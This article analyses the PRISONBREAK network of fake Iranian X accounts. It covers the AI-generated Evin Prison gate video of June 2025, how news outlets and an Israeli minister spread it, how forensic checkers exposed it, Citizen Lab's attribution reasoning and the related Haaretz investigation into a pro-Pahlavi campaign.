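# Media and political reaction to the PRISONBREAK deepfake operation against Iranians

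## June 2025: the fake Evin Prison video and those who shared it

PRISONBREAK is researchers' name for a network of 53 fake accounts on the social media platform X. The accounts posed as ordinary Iranians and urged others to overthrow Iran's government, often with videos made by artificial intelligence (AI). The Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto unit that investigates digital threats to human rights, exposed the network on 2 October 2025. In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Scott and colleagues (2025) judged that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor under its close supervision, most probably ran the network, though they could not prove this.

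Researchers call campaigns like PRISONBREAK influence operations, meaning organised and usually covert efforts to change what a target audience believes or does. Their basic tool is the inauthentic account, which is run in the name of an invented person or group, or of a real one that does not control it. A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI so that it appears to show a real person or event. The deepfake that led researchers to PRISONBREAK was six seconds of black-and-white footage that appeared to show a prison gate blowing up. Israel's foreign minister and several of the world's largest news organisations published it as real, more than three months before Citizen Lab named the network and published its findings.

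### The war and the prison

The clip appeared near the end of the Twelve-Day War. On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked military, nuclear and infrastructure sites in Iran and killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists. Iran answered with ballistic missiles and drones. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire took hold on 24 June. According to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2025), Iran's government put the country's death toll at 1,062, a US-based Iranian rights group counted 1,190, and Israel's foreign ministry reported 30 civilians killed in Israel. Israel said it aimed to damage Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu also called on Iranians to stand up to their rulers, which led to speculation that Israel wanted the government to fall.

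Evin Prison, a 43-hectare compound in Tehran, has been the main prison for Iran's political detainees since the 1979 revolution. Its inmates include dissidents, human rights defenders and foreign or dual nationals whom the state holds to use as leverage. More than 1,500 people were probably inside on 23 June, when Israel bombed it during visiting hours. The strikes destroyed the main southern entrance and another in the north. They also damaged the visitation hall, the clinic, the central kitchen and wards where political prisoners were held.

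Iran's judiciary said the attack killed 80 people, including prison staff, conscripts, prisoners, visitors, neighbours and a social worker's five-year-old son. Informed sources told Human Rights Watch that the true figure was probably higher. The organisation found no evidence of a military target in the compound and called the attack an apparent war crime. Amnesty International, in *Iran*, demanded a criminal investigation on similar grounds. The Israeli military called the prison a symbol of oppression and alleged, without giving evidence, that Iran ran intelligence operations against Israel from there.

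### 23 June in Tehran time

Human Rights Watch used satellite images, heat readings, informed sources and the first videos posted online to determine when the strikes began and ended. Fittarelli and colleagues later compared the timing of the network's posts with that period.

| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:17 | The first Israeli strike hits the prison. |
| 11:52 | @kavehhhame posts a text about an explosion at Evin, the network's first known post on the attack. |
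| 12:05 | @KarNiloufar, the network's oldest account, posts the fake security-camera video of the gate. |
| 12:06 | A user with no known link to the network posts the earliest apparently organic video of the aftermath that the researchers found on X. |
| 12:09 | A network account claims to have heard the explosions. @TelAviv_Tehran, an account outside the network, posts a different AI video, of the prison burning. |
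| 12:18 | The strikes end. |
| 12:36 | The network starts calling on the people of Tehran to go to Evin and free the prisoners. |
| By about 13:18 | @KarNiloufar posts a second, edited video with the same call. |

The 11:52 post came 35 minutes after the first strike, so it does not by itself show that the network knew of the attack in advance. One of its hashtags, which translates as "8 o'clock cry", ties the attack to the network's existing campaign. Fittarelli and colleagues found that the accounts had been urging Iranians since 20 June to shout "Death to Khamenei" from their balconies at eight each evening.

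The video of the gate appeared 48 minutes after the first strike, while bombs were still falling. Fittarelli and colleagues took that timing as a sign that the operation was premeditated. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a six-second clip based on an old photograph does not take long to make. The researchers acknowledged that a professional group could conceivably have produced the material quickly and without advance notice, though they thought this less likely.

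Eurovision News Spotlight wrote in *Fact-Check Dispatch*, its digest of fact-checks from European newsrooms, that journalists have a "golden window of about 30 minutes" after an event before old and unrelated clips crowd out eyewitness material. The earliest genuine video from Evin that the researchers found appeared after that window had passed, one minute after the fake.

From 12:36 p.m. the accounts began inciting people in Tehran to go to the prison, assuring them that the attack was about to end and that the area was safe. The area was dangerous. Two political prisoners wrote that inmates had pulled 15 to 20 bodies from the rubble by 2 p.m., and Iranian police later reported disposing of two unexploded munitions on the site.

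Fittarelli and colleagues found almost no organic engagement with the appeals, except for @KarNiloufar's second video, which drew 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes. This video, which was separate from the gate clip, mixed AI-generated images with apparently real footage of security officers abusing detainees, and it looked professionally edited. It appeared within an hour of the last strike, which the researchers took as further strong evidence that the operators knew of the attack beforehand.

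The call failed. Security forces took control of the prison that afternoon and moved the inmates to other jails. Human Rights Watch reported that the authorities held them there in overcrowded and filthy conditions and refused to disclose where some of them were. Some of the intended audience may have been unable to respond to the call, because Iran had imposed a near-total internet blackout by 18 June and restored only some connections from 21 June.

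*Israel and Iran Usher in New Era of Psychological Warfare* (Myers, Odenheimer and Solomon, 2025), a widely read New York Times article, differs from this timeline. It reported that in the hours before the bombing, Persian-language posts had foreshadowed the attack and urged Iranians to come and free the prisoners. Later evidence does not support this for the PRISONBREAK accounts, whose first known post on the attack appeared after the bombing began and whose calls to march followed after it ended. The reporters may have meant other accounts, but they named none.

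### From Telegram to a minister to the news

The table records when the gate clip appeared on @KarNiloufar, which may not be where it first appeared. GetReal, a company that detects deepfakes, traced the earliest version it could find to a Telegram channel called "Iran Human Rights Society". The post there read, "Now is the time to help the prisoners." Amnesty International also found that the clip had surfaced first on Persian-language Telegram channels, but could not trace its original source. These findings don't rule out PRISONBREAK as the source, because whoever ran its X accounts could have used Telegram too, but no one has shown that the network made the clip.

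Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, then posted the video on his X account. He wrote that Israel had warned Iran to stop targeting civilians, and ended, "Viva la libertad, carajo!" ("Long live freedom, damn it!"). The number in an X post's address encodes when it was posted, which for Sa'ar's was about 13:10 Tehran time, a little over an hour after @KarNiloufar's. Amnesty International says Sa'ar posted minutes after the defence minister, Israel Katz. Human Rights Watch timed a post by Katz confirming the strike at 13:21, so either Katz posted more than once or one of these times is wrong. None of the investigators established where Sa'ar found the clip or whether he knew it was fake.

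Major outlets used the footage after Sa'ar, a senior minister, shared it, according to a check of the video by Taouk and Hair (2025). The Australian broadcaster ABC published the check, and the New Zealand site NZCity carried it as *Video of explosion at Iran's Evin Prison suspected of AI manipulation*. The network seems to have hoped to reach newsrooms directly. Its accounts regularly tagged BBC Persian, Voice of America's Persian service and Iran International, but there is no evidence that any editor found the gate clip through such a tag. A newsroom that took the clip from Sa'ar was relying on a named official of the government that had carried out the strike, and the strike itself was real.

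The outlets known to have used the clip are these:

- The New York Times, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD all featured or referred to it. DW, in *Fact check* (2025), found that all three had since deleted the footage and added disclaimers. The Times told readers that the clip "appears to have been digitally manipulated". Three weeks later, in the article by Myers and colleagues, it again acknowledged that it had first reported the video as real.
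- Sky News shared it at once, as did the BBC, according to Alimardani and Gregory (2025), in *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World*.
- Newsweek ran a story that Fittarelli and colleagues linked as their example of press that the clip had fooled.

None of these accounts mentions a correction by Sky News or Newsweek.

The BBC broadcast or published the clip, then withdrew it. BBC Persian later flagged the video as "fabricated" in a post whose serial number dates it to 25 June. Meanwhile, the PRISONBREAK network produced a counterfeit BBC Persian news bulletin that included the gate clip. The BBC confirmed to Fittarelli and colleagues that it had never made or published that bulletin.

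### How the forgery came apart

The first public doubts came within about a day. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of GetReal, said that the clip's quality was too poor for GetReal's detection models. His team instead searched for a source image and found a 2023 photograph of the prison entrance that matched the video's first frame, including shrubs that were oddly bare for June. Farid concluded that someone had probably fed the photograph to an image-to-video generator, a tool that turns a still picture into a short video.

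DW traced the photograph to a May 2023 Voice of America article in Persian, and from there to an X post from January 2023, which was presumably its source. The photograph and the video show the same tiles missing to the left of the entrance. Summer pictures of the prison show dense foliage in the same place, as do news photographs of the real damage. Other checkers pointed to smaller flaws in the video. The straight edges of a door wobble after the blast, and a label in the corner reads "CAMERA 07" in English rather than Persian. CBS News, in *AI-generated videos are fueling falsehoods about Iran-Israel conflict, researchers say*, also reported an incorrect sign above the door.

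WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, separately examined the clip through its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a group of experts who analyse suspected fakes on request. Alimardani and Gregory, who both work at WITNESS, wrote in July that the clip contained still images of the gates from an article published in 2021, and that the force had corroborated the finding of probable AI manipulation. DW and GetReal had pointed to a picture from 2023. The same photograph may have circulated earlier than DW realised, or WITNESS may have matched a different one. The discrepancy has little effect on the main finding, because the picture is far older than the strike on either date.

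The clip almost certainly does not show the strike, because its shrubs are leafless and it exactly matches an old photograph. The claim that AI made it is a less certain inference, and in the summer most examiners qualified it with "likely", "probably" or "more likely". Amnesty International wrote only of digital manipulation. By October, Fittarelli and colleagues were calling the video AI-generated without qualification.

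The match with an old photograph was lucky. No earlier image turned up to settle whether another video from the same war was fake. On 15 June Iranian state media circulated a recording of a security-camera screen that appeared to show an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Tehran. Here too the strike and its victims were real. Some of the rapid response force's detection tools found signs of generative AI in the footage, and its experts noticed physical inconsistencies, but neither Farid nor BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, found conclusive evidence of fakery. Alimardani and Gregory still called the case unresolved six weeks later.

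### The first readings, before the network had a name

By the end of June, Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, in South Carolina, had told CBS News that the X account that posted the clip within minutes of the attack showed signs of being inauthentic. The hub's researchers also described a coordinated group of X accounts that pushed Iranian opposition messages to weaken confidence in the government. Darren Linvill, the hub's co-director, thought AI mainly allowed people to do such work "cheaper, faster, and at greater scale", rather than changing its nature. He did not know who was behind the videos. Neither Israeli nor Iranian officials had commented on whether the prison clip was authentic.

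By 15 July the attribution to Israel had become firmer. Myers and colleagues, citing researchers who had tracked the posts and the video, called them "part of an Israeli ruse" and wrote of a network of X accounts "attributed to Israel". They did not set out the evidence for either statement. The Israeli military and an Iranian official at the United Nations declined to answer their questions about psychological operations. Their article made the central allegation in an influential newspaper eleven weeks before Citizen Lab published the case for it.

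Linvill told The New York Times that the clip had appeared almost immediately on X and Telegram and then spread through a coordinated network of inauthentic accounts, "reaching millions of people". He called it a striking example of coordination between "kinetic and psychological warfare" ("kinetic" is the military term for physical force). But Fittarelli and colleagues later found that the network's more successful posts drew tens of thousands of views and that organic engagement was limited. If millions did see the gate clip, most of them probably saw it because Sa'ar and the news media had shared it.

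Alimardani and Gregory wrote the longest analysis of that summer, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published on 28 July. They did not discuss a network. They called the clip "the Israeli footage" because an Israeli minister had posted it, and their main concern was that it hid the casualties. It showed a neat blast at a gate, as if Israel had carried out a surgical strike to open the prison, while the real bombs had killed visitors, passers-by and some of the prisoners Israel claimed to be freeing. A contact in Tehran had sent WITNESS a genuine video that day, filmed from a nearby apartment, with the message "They are trying to open Evin." Earlier, days after an Israeli strike killed a young poet and her family in his neighbourhood, he had assured them that Israel had nothing to do with people like him.

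Alimardani and Gregory blamed both governments for this confusion. Iran had cut off the internet and left its citizens with state news that played down the damage. When connections returned, Iranians found Israeli messages about precision strikes. Iran's side also produced many fakes, and state television broadcast AI-made pictures of Israeli F-35 jets supposedly shot down. Farid worried that fake content would make people doubt everything else they saw, telling DW that "suddenly everything is suspect". Alimardani and Gregory raised the same worry in political terms, noting that people had already used false claims of AI manipulation to discredit real footage, an advantage often called the liar's dividend.

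They directed their proposals at technology companies and regulators. They wanted detection tools that work on compressed social media video and in languages other than English, and labels or embedded data that record how media was made. Drawing on Iran's record, they said these labels should never identify who made a video, because a government that hunts dissidents would immediately use a register of who made each one.

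## October 2025: what Citizen Lab found and how sure it was

Darren Linvill's team at Clemson had spotted the accounts by the end of June. It passed 37 of them to Citizen Lab, whose researchers expanded the list to 53 and published their findings (Fittarelli et al.) on 2 October 2025. The report's web page now shows 14 October, but the document itself is dated 2 October. Linvill is one of the report's five authors, so his remarks to CBS News and The New York Times that summer do not independently corroborate its findings.

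Citizen Lab had high confidence that the accounts were fake and that a professional team ran them. It was less sure who employed that team, and wrote that it could not "conclusively attribute" the network.

### From 37 accounts to 53

Linvill's team had chosen the first 37 accounts because they resembled one another. The accounts posted at the same hours and through X's website, although most people use the phone app. Their profile pictures were stolen and, like their biographies, did not identify anyone. They published the same material, down to identical strings of hashtags. All had joined X in 2023, and almost all had posted nothing until January 2025.

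Fittarelli and colleagues then collected each account's visible details by hand: join date, biography, followers, links, pictures and partly hidden email address. Clemson supplied bulk data on the posts, which it got through an outside platform that X had authorised. The researchers looked for shared hashtags, links and posting times, and mapped the relationships between accounts. To judge whether a video was AI-generated, they checked it for malformed fingers, hair and eyes, distorted bodies, crowds that moved unnaturally, and looping pictures or sound. They also used online detection tools such as Image Whisperer and Hive.

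Citizen Lab did not publish the criteria it used to add 16 accounts to the first 37, which Clemson had picked. This affects how much its statistics can prove, because most of them measure traits that Clemson had used to pick those 37. For example, if accounts are selected for having been silent until January 2025, nearly all their posts will come after that date. The figures describe the network well, but only some of them are independent evidence that it exists.

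The list also has two small errors, neither of which changes the findings much. The text gives 2023 as the joining year for every account, but the appendix lists February 2025 for @NPiruzi. The text also includes @nnikafaz43 in the network, but that name is not among the 53 listed.

### The signs of coordination

The best evidence is the email addresses, which were not among Clemson's criteria. About half the accounts, including @KarNiloufar, which posted the fake video of the prison gate, appear to have registered with the same unusual email domain. The researchers saw only a masked version of it: the letter b, eight asterisks and a three-character ending. It was not Gmail, Outlook or Hotmail, and it had the wrong number of characters for better-known services such as btinternet.com. They thought it might be an obscure provider or a domain that the operators owned. The hidden letters could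 differ between addresses, but it would be very odd for half of a group of unconnected Iranians to have used rare providers whose names all began with b and had the same length.

The network published about 99.5% of its posts after its accounts became active in January 2025. The earlier posts were all reposts of other people's material. According to the join dates in the appendix, 23 of the 53 accounts joined in August 2023 and another nine in September, which suggests that somebody opened accounts in batches. The dates don't show that the people who ran the accounts in 2025 had been planning the campaign since 2023, because dealers sell old, unused accounts.

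At least 75% of the posts came from X's desktop site. Fittarelli and colleagues took this as a sign that staff at workstations each ran one or more accounts.

The posting hours point the same way. Activity picked up at 9:30 a.m. Tehran time, rose sharply at 10:30, began to fall after 6:30 p.m. and almost stopped between 12:30 a.m. and 9:30 a.m. Ordinary users also sleep at night, but few of them start posting less just as they finish work. In Israeli summer time, three hours ahead of Greenwich, the main period of activity runs from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. Turkey, Saudi Arabia and, in summer, much of eastern Europe keep the same time, and Tehran is only half an hour ahead. The hours are therefore good evidence that the operators were posting as a job, but poor evidence of which country they were in. A breakdown by day of the week might have helped, since most Israelis work from Sunday to Thursday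 and most Europeans from Monday to Friday, but the researchers did not publish one.

The profile photos are the weakest sign. In 30 of the 53, the face was partly or completely hidden, but real Iranians who call for the overthrow of their government also have good reason to hide theirs. It is more telling that the researchers found a large majority of the pictures on Pinterest, an image-sharing site, and two on stock photo sites.

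### What the accounts posted

Several accounts lied about where their videos came from, which gave the researchers a more direct reason to call them fake. Between 20 and 22 June the network published 23 posts and at least nine videos about the "8 o'clock cry", its balcony protest campaign. On 21 June @amirhosstav shared a video of chanting and claimed to have filmed it in its neighbourhood. An unrelated account had posted the same scene on 15 June. The later version was cropped and recoloured, but the roof, the foliage, the light and an aerial all matched. Two other accounts did much the same on 23 June, one with a video that Voice of America's Persian service had shared six days earlier.

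Part of the Voice of America soundtrack also appeared with different images in a video where the picture loops but the chanting does not. At least seven network accounts reposted that video. In another clip, the chanting cuts out after nine seconds, somebody speaks in the background, and the chanting resumes at twelve seconds. Most of the balcony videos were so dark or grainy that nobody in them was visible. The editing was crude and did not require AI. The researchers also could not establish whether the original recordings were genuine.

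The network was already active on 13 June, the first day of the war, when it shared at least nine posts showing apparent unrest, including a burning vehicle that it said belonged to the Iranian military. Fittarelli and colleagues describe these videos inconsistently. In one place they write that they could not verify them and that some may have been made with AI, but in another they call them "likely AI-generated". The first description is safer because they give no evidence for the second.

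On 15 June the accounts told Iranians to withdraw their money from cash machines, claiming that the government was stealing it to flee abroad. At least two posts included videos of bank queues turning into riots. In one, a person's body blurs and loses its shape, a common fault in AI video. A false rumour about banks can do harm even when few people believe it, because those who rush to withdraw their savings give others a reason to follow.

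The next day @KarNiloufar posted a picture of what looked like a BBC Persian article reporting that 90 senior officials were leaving Iran one after another. The account said BBC Persian had deleted the article within five minutes, which would explain why nobody could find it. The BBC confirmed that it had never published the piece. Two fake BBC Persian videos followed in the last week of June, one of them the bulletin that included the gate clip. The network also shared headlines from Afkar News, an Iranian site, with links that led to no article. One announced the fall of the Revolutionary Guards' command centre for suppressing unrest in Tehran.

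After the ceasefire on 24 June, the accounts questioned the truce and posed as workers who had not been paid. Over the summer they turned to Iran's water and electricity shortages, which were real. Some of this material was factual, including a clip quoting a water expert on how soon a dam near Tehran would run dry. Some was obvious caricature, such as an AI video of Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei stealing water from a baby.

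The most elaborate forgery of the summer was a YouTube video that several network accounts shared in August. In it, Shervin Hajipour and two other well-known singers, Mehdi Yarrahi and Toomaj Salehi, appeared to perform "Baraye", Hajipour's song that had become the anthem of the "Woman, Life, Freedom" protests of 2022–23. The new lyrics complained about the water crisis and called openly for revolution. The singers' likenesses were AI-generated and had obvious errors. Hajipour's double walks backwards, and Salehi's neck tattoo appears twice in one shot and vanishes in another. All three men live in Iran and have been in prison for supporting the protests. A court sentenced Salehi to death in 2024, though the sentence was later overturned. A forged call for revolt in their voices could have put them in danger again, whatever its effect on the audience.

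### How many people it reached

Not many people watched the song. When the researchers checked, the video had 466 views on YouTube and the channel had 287 subscribers.

The balcony videos drew the most views as a group, with 20,000 to 60,000 each, far above the network's normal level. @KarNiloufar's second Evin video was in the same range. Fittarelli and colleagues did not publish a total for the whole network.

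The view counts are also a poor measure of persuasion. The network pushed its posts into X Communities, discussion groups on the platform. Three were for opponents of the Iranian government and had between 2,900 and 6,700 members. A fourth, with 17,600, existed so that members could follow one another to inflate their follower counts. The researchers thought the operators might also have paid X to promote posts. One balcony post had more than 25,000 views but few likes or replies, which would fit with views coming from promotion rather than from people sharing it.

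The figures also do not show how many viewers were in Iran. The balcony campaign began during the internet blackout, so much of its early audience was probably abroad.

In a podcast interview a month after publication, Fittarelli said more bluntly that the campaign "never had any traction in real life", a line Citizen Lab quoted in its announcement of the episode, *Prison Break* (2025). That fits the figures for X, but view counts from the network's own accounts leave out people who saw the gate clip in the news.

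### @TelAviv_Tehran

The researchers also examined an account outside the network. @TelAviv_Tehran, which joined X in May 2025, promoted friendship between Israelis and Iranians and urged Iranians to rise against their rulers. Its presenter was a young woman called Sarina, supposedly a reporter in Iran. She was AI-generated, as the account admitted in one post. In July, The New York Times had described similar Persian video messages, in which an AI-generated woman claimed that life in Tehran was normal when most people had left the city. The newspaper did not name the account behind them, so the woman may or may not have been Sarina.

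Fittarelli and colleagues connected @TelAviv_Tehran to PRISONBREAK mainly through the accounts that reposted both. They examined one @TelAviv_Tehran post with 163 reposts and could see 83 of the reposting accounts on X. Seventy of those looked like purchased-engagement accounts, which a company runs and rents out to make its customers seem popular. All 70 had also shared at least one PRISONBREAK post.

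An overlap of 70 out of 70 is striking, but the sample came from a single post, and a firm that sells reposts can have many customers. The researchers did not report how many of these accounts had also promoted unrelated causes. If most had, the overlap would show only that both clients used the same supplier.

The shared videos are harder to dismiss. The appendix lists five that both the network and @TelAviv_Tehran published, and the numbers in the posts' addresses show when each went up. On 24 June @NPiruzi posted an AI parody of the film *Downfall*, with Khamenei in Hitler's place, and @TelAviv_Tehran posted it 13 minutes later. The next day @TelAviv_Tehran was first to post a montage of protests and executions, and a network account followed within six minutes. One side simply copying the other cannot explain both cases, so either the two teams watched each other closely or they drew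 on a common stock of videos.

@TelAviv_Tehran had apparently registered with Gmail and behaved somewhat differently from the network's accounts. Citizen Lab still concluded, with medium confidence, that it and the network were at least partly coordinated.

### Three governments and ten pieces of evidence

Fittarelli and colleagues used analysis of competing hypotheses, a method Richards Heuer developed for the CIA, to decide who ran PRISONBREAK. The analyst lists the possible explanations and the evidence, marks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and looks for the explanation with the least evidence against it. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well does not help to choose between them.

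The researchers rated the likelihood of three possible operators: high for the Israeli government, acting alone or through a contractor; medium-high for the US government; and low for any other government.

| Evidence | Israel | United States | Another government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge of Israeli military action | Fits | Unclear | Does not fit |
| Posts timed to match that action | Fits | Unclear | Does not fit |
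| Professional use of AI video | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Consistent use of Persian | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Open calls for an uprising | Fits | Fits | Unclear |
| Coordination with a pro-Israel account | Fits | Unclear | Does not fit |
| Activity began on 19 January 2025, the day before Donald Trump's inauguration | Fits | Unclear | Unclear |
| Posting hours match a Middle Eastern working day | Fits | Unclear | Fits for some |
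| Similar to other campaigns attributed to Israel | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Israel's foreign minister posted the gate clip an hour after the network and never retracted it | Fits | Unclear | Does not fit |

Israel fits all ten items. The evidence against US responsibility is weaker than Citizen Lab's text suggests. Citizen Lab wrote that the posting hours, the promotion of a pro-Israel account and Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar's post were inconsistent with it, but its table marks all three as unclear. Only the resemblance to other Israeli campaigns clearly counts against US responsibility. Citizen Lab's example was an investigation by the journalists Jack Poulson and Lee Fang into Persian-language advertisements that apparently sought recruits for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Such a resemblance is weak evidence, since two allies can pursue the same goal in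 similar ways.

Citizen Lab had other reasons for ranking the United States second. Trump did not publicly support regime change in Iran until 22 June, long after the network became active. American officials also apparently did not know in advance about Israel's strike on Hamas leaders in Qatar that September, so they might not have known about the Evin strike either.

The ratings make more sense as a ranking of how well each explanation fits than as probabilities. If only one government ran the network, probabilities of "high" for Israel and "medium-high" for the United States would add up to more than 100%.

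Some of the ten items also overlap. The researchers inferred the operators' prior knowledge of Israeli plans from the timing of the posts, which they also list as a separate item. Sa'ar's post adds little, because the clip was already circulating on X and Telegram, where he could have found it.

The bigger gap is that all three candidates are governments. An Iranian exile group, a private donor or a team of pro-Israel volunteers could also have wanted an uprising, written good Persian and paid for AI video and reposts. Citizen Lab addressed such possibilities in one sentence of its conclusion, where it called it "highly unlikely" that an outsider without advance knowledge could have prepared the material in time. It had noted earlier that Israeli companies such as Team Jorge and Archimedes Group sell covert influence campaigns to clients around the world. This makes a contractor plausible,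 but its client would not necessarily have been Israel, and no evidence links either company to PRISONBREAK.

So the case for a government, and for Israel in particular, depends heavily on whether the operators knew about the attack before it happened.

### What someone could make in 48 minutes

@KarNiloufar posted the gate clip 48 minutes after the first bomb hit Evin. If the operators knew nothing beforehand, they would have had to learn of the strike, find a picture of the gate, turn it into a video, make it look like security footage and upload it in that time.

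They certainly knew of an explosion by 11:52, when another account in the network posted about it. Human Rights Watch knew of no advance warning from Israel, but people in Tehran could hear the bombs, and a team whose job was to follow Iranian social media would have noticed quickly.

The 2023 photograph that DW traced was public and easy to find. Image-to-video tools can usually animate a photograph in minutes, and Alimardani and Gregory noted that realistic AI video was becoming available on mainstream consumer platforms. It is also quick to turn the result black and white, lower its quality and add a camera label. The poor quality saved time because it hid faults that a careful editor would otherwise have had to fix.

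An experienced operator could probably have done all this in well under 48 minutes, and perhaps in the 13 minutes after the network's first post. The team was also at work by then, since its busy hours began at 10:30. The clip's quick release alone is therefore only modest evidence of foreknowledge.

Other details strengthen the case somewhat. The clip showed an explosion at the main entrance, which Israel did hit. Someone who knew only that bombs were falling on a large compound would have had to guess the spot, although the gate was the obvious choice, since it is the part of Evin that people photograph and blowing it open suits a story about freeing prisoners. @KarNiloufar's second video is better evidence because it was edited more carefully. Its post number puts it at 13:05, an hour after the first and 108 minutes after the strikes began. That is little time to make a polished film from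 nothing, but it would be easier for a team that already had AI images and footage of abuse by security officers, as one that had spent months attacking the Iranian government might.

@TelAviv_Tehran published its own AI video of the prison on fire at 12:09. If the same people ran both accounts, posting two different videos in four minutes suggests preparation. If different people ran them, someone else produced a video of the attack within 52 minutes, so either that person also had inside knowledge or it was possible to make such a video that quickly without it.

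Some facts suggest that the network did not know about the attack in advance. A team that knew the hour of the attack could have posted at 11:17, but the network first posted 35 minutes later, though it may have waited deliberately to avoid giving itself away. Its assurances that the attack was ending began at 12:36, 18 minutes after the last strike, when anyone nearby could hear that the bombing had stopped. The earliest copy of the clip that GetReal found was on Telegram, Taouk and Hair reported. If the clip appeared there before 12:05, whoever made it worked even faster, but the network may have copied it rather than made it.

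The posts from the war's first day are also weak evidence. Fittarelli and colleagues wrote that the network shared its videos of unrest at the same time as Israel's first attacks, which came early in the morning. But the two posts they reproduced from that day went up at 12:17 and 16:39 Tehran time, according to their post numbers, and by then anyone could have made or found such videos.

Foreknowledge remains more likely than not, mainly because of the second Evin video and the months of preparation behind the accounts. But it is an inference from suggestive details, and the table lists it as a fact. Without foreknowledge, Israel is still the best candidate among governments because of the link with @TelAviv_Tehran and the network's close attention to Israel's war, but the argument against private groups, which the researchers never rated, is weaker.

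### The records that X holds

Fittarelli and colleagues acknowledged that they could not name an agency or tell whether one had done the work itself or hired a company. They blamed this largely on social media platforms, which restrict researchers' access to the data behind an account. They had sent X the list of accounts two days before publication.

X could unmask the email domain at once. It presumably also has the IP addresses and devices the operators used to log in, and the payment details for any posts they promoted. These records could show whether the 53 accounts were run from one office, whether @TelAviv_Tehran was run from there too, and whether the operators paid for promotion, which the researchers could only suspect. Telegram's records would be more useful for the gate clip, because they could show who posted the earliest copy and when.

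On 21 November 2025, seven weeks after the report, X began to show the country where an account is based, where its owner created it, and how often it had changed its name. Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) warned that this could expose people to repression by their own governments, a serious risk for the real Iranian dissidents whom PRISONBREAK imitated. The location labels are also weak evidence of who runs a network. The Cipher Brief, a US national security publication, pointed out that users can disguise their location and that the labels alone do not establish who is responsible. Investigators still need platforms' internal data and knowledge of the region. Even those data might identify only a contractor and not its client, because X would not have the contract.

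## October 2025: how the press reported the findings

On 3 October 2025, a day after the date on Citizen Lab's report, the Israeli newspaper Haaretz and its business paper, TheMarker, published an investigation into another network of fake Iranian accounts, which promoted Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah. Insiders told the papers that the network operated from Israel and that the Israeli state indirectly paid for it. The article also described PRISONBREAK. Several outlets abroad then relied more on Haaretz's article than on Citizen Lab's report, and some of them treated the two networks as one.

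### The campaign for Reza Pahlavi

Gur Megiddo wrote the investigation, and the Arabic news site NoonPost later published a full translation titled *عودة الشاه* (2026) ("The Return of the Shah"). The investigation begins with Pahlavi's first official visit to Israel, in early 2023. His host was Gila Gamliel, a member of Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's Likud party who was then intelligence minister and later became science minister. When journalists asked how people had reacted to the trip, Pahlavi told them to look at social media and judge for themselves.

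The operation that Megiddo uncovered started later, after the Gaza war broke out in October 2023, so it can't have produced the reactions Pahlavi had in mind. But it would have misled anyone who followed the same advice in 2025.

Five people with direct knowledge of the project told the papers that it had recruited native Persian speakers. It used fake Iranian personas on X and Instagram, and AI tools helped write messages, produce content and spread the main themes. Three of the five said they had personally seen the network push pro-Pahlavi messages. The project was part of a larger Israeli effort to influence social media, which also had English and German campaigns.

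A private body that receives government support paid for the operation, and outside suppliers who were free to work for other clients did some of the work. Megiddo's article does not name the body, the suppliers, or any official who approved what the accounts wrote. The five sources' accounts therefore support calling the campaign "Israeli-funded" but not "run by the Israeli government."

Two sources said the operation had also tried to boost Gamliel's posts. Some of those involved were unhappy about the pressure to promote a politician with what was ultimately taxpayers' money.

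The promotion of Gamliel also helped to expose the network. An AI-made video called "Next Year in Free Tehran" showed Gamliel, Netanyahu and Pahlavi walking through the Iranian capital with their spouses. It drew far more views than most of the minister's posts, though much of its popularity was probably artificial. Two independent Israeli researchers, Nitzan Yasur and Gil Feldman, found that the users spreading it included a group that promoted only Iran-related content. Bar Peleg reported their discovery in Haaretz before Megiddo's investigation. At that stage the network looked like a possible foreign operation with an unclear audience, but Megiddo's sources said it only appeared to be foreign.

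The researchers had found nearly 1,000 suspicious accounts, although Megiddo cautioned that they did not all belong to one campaign. More than 100 were created at the same time during the war of June 2025. Many others dated from 2022, when Iranians were protesting against the compulsory headscarf. According to the sources, the operation began at least a year later. The operators may have bought old accounts, or the researchers may have included some real monarchists by mistake.

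Raz Zimmt, an Iran specialist at the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, thought that backing Pahlavi was a mistake. He told the papers that most Iranians wanted change but dreamed of a normal life rather than a restored monarchy, and that Pahlavi had not been in Iran since the late 1970s. Israel's public support also strengthened Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei's claim that Israel and the United States wanted to make Iran a client kingdom again. Zimmt agreed that the relationship looked more like public relations than diplomacy, and found it strange to conduct it in the open. Secret support carries the same risk once exposed, because it gives Khamenei some evidence for his claim.

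A similar allegation followed Israel's election in October 2026. Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Fake X accounts posing as Iranians campaigned for Netanyahu during Israeli elections* (2026) cited a report that hundreds of supposedly Iranian accounts had campaigned for the prime minister. Iran's government has an obvious interest in that story, and the resemblance alone does not link those accounts to the 2025 network.

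### How far the two networks overlapped

The Haaretz investigation and Citizen Lab's report are not fully independent of each other. The papers began looking into Israel's Persian-language campaigns after a tip from Citizen Lab, which also shared its PRISONBREAK findings with them before publication. Megiddo wrote that the papers had verified those findings independently over several weeks, but did not explain how.

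The evidence for the two networks also differs. Megiddo had insiders who described the Pahlavi campaign. Fittarelli and colleagues had email domains, posting hours and copied videos, but nobody who had worked on PRISONBREAK. If the five sources told the truth, Israel's role in the Pahlavi campaign is better established than its role in PRISONBREAK. An article that merges the two wrongly treats the sources' accounts as evidence about PRISONBREAK.

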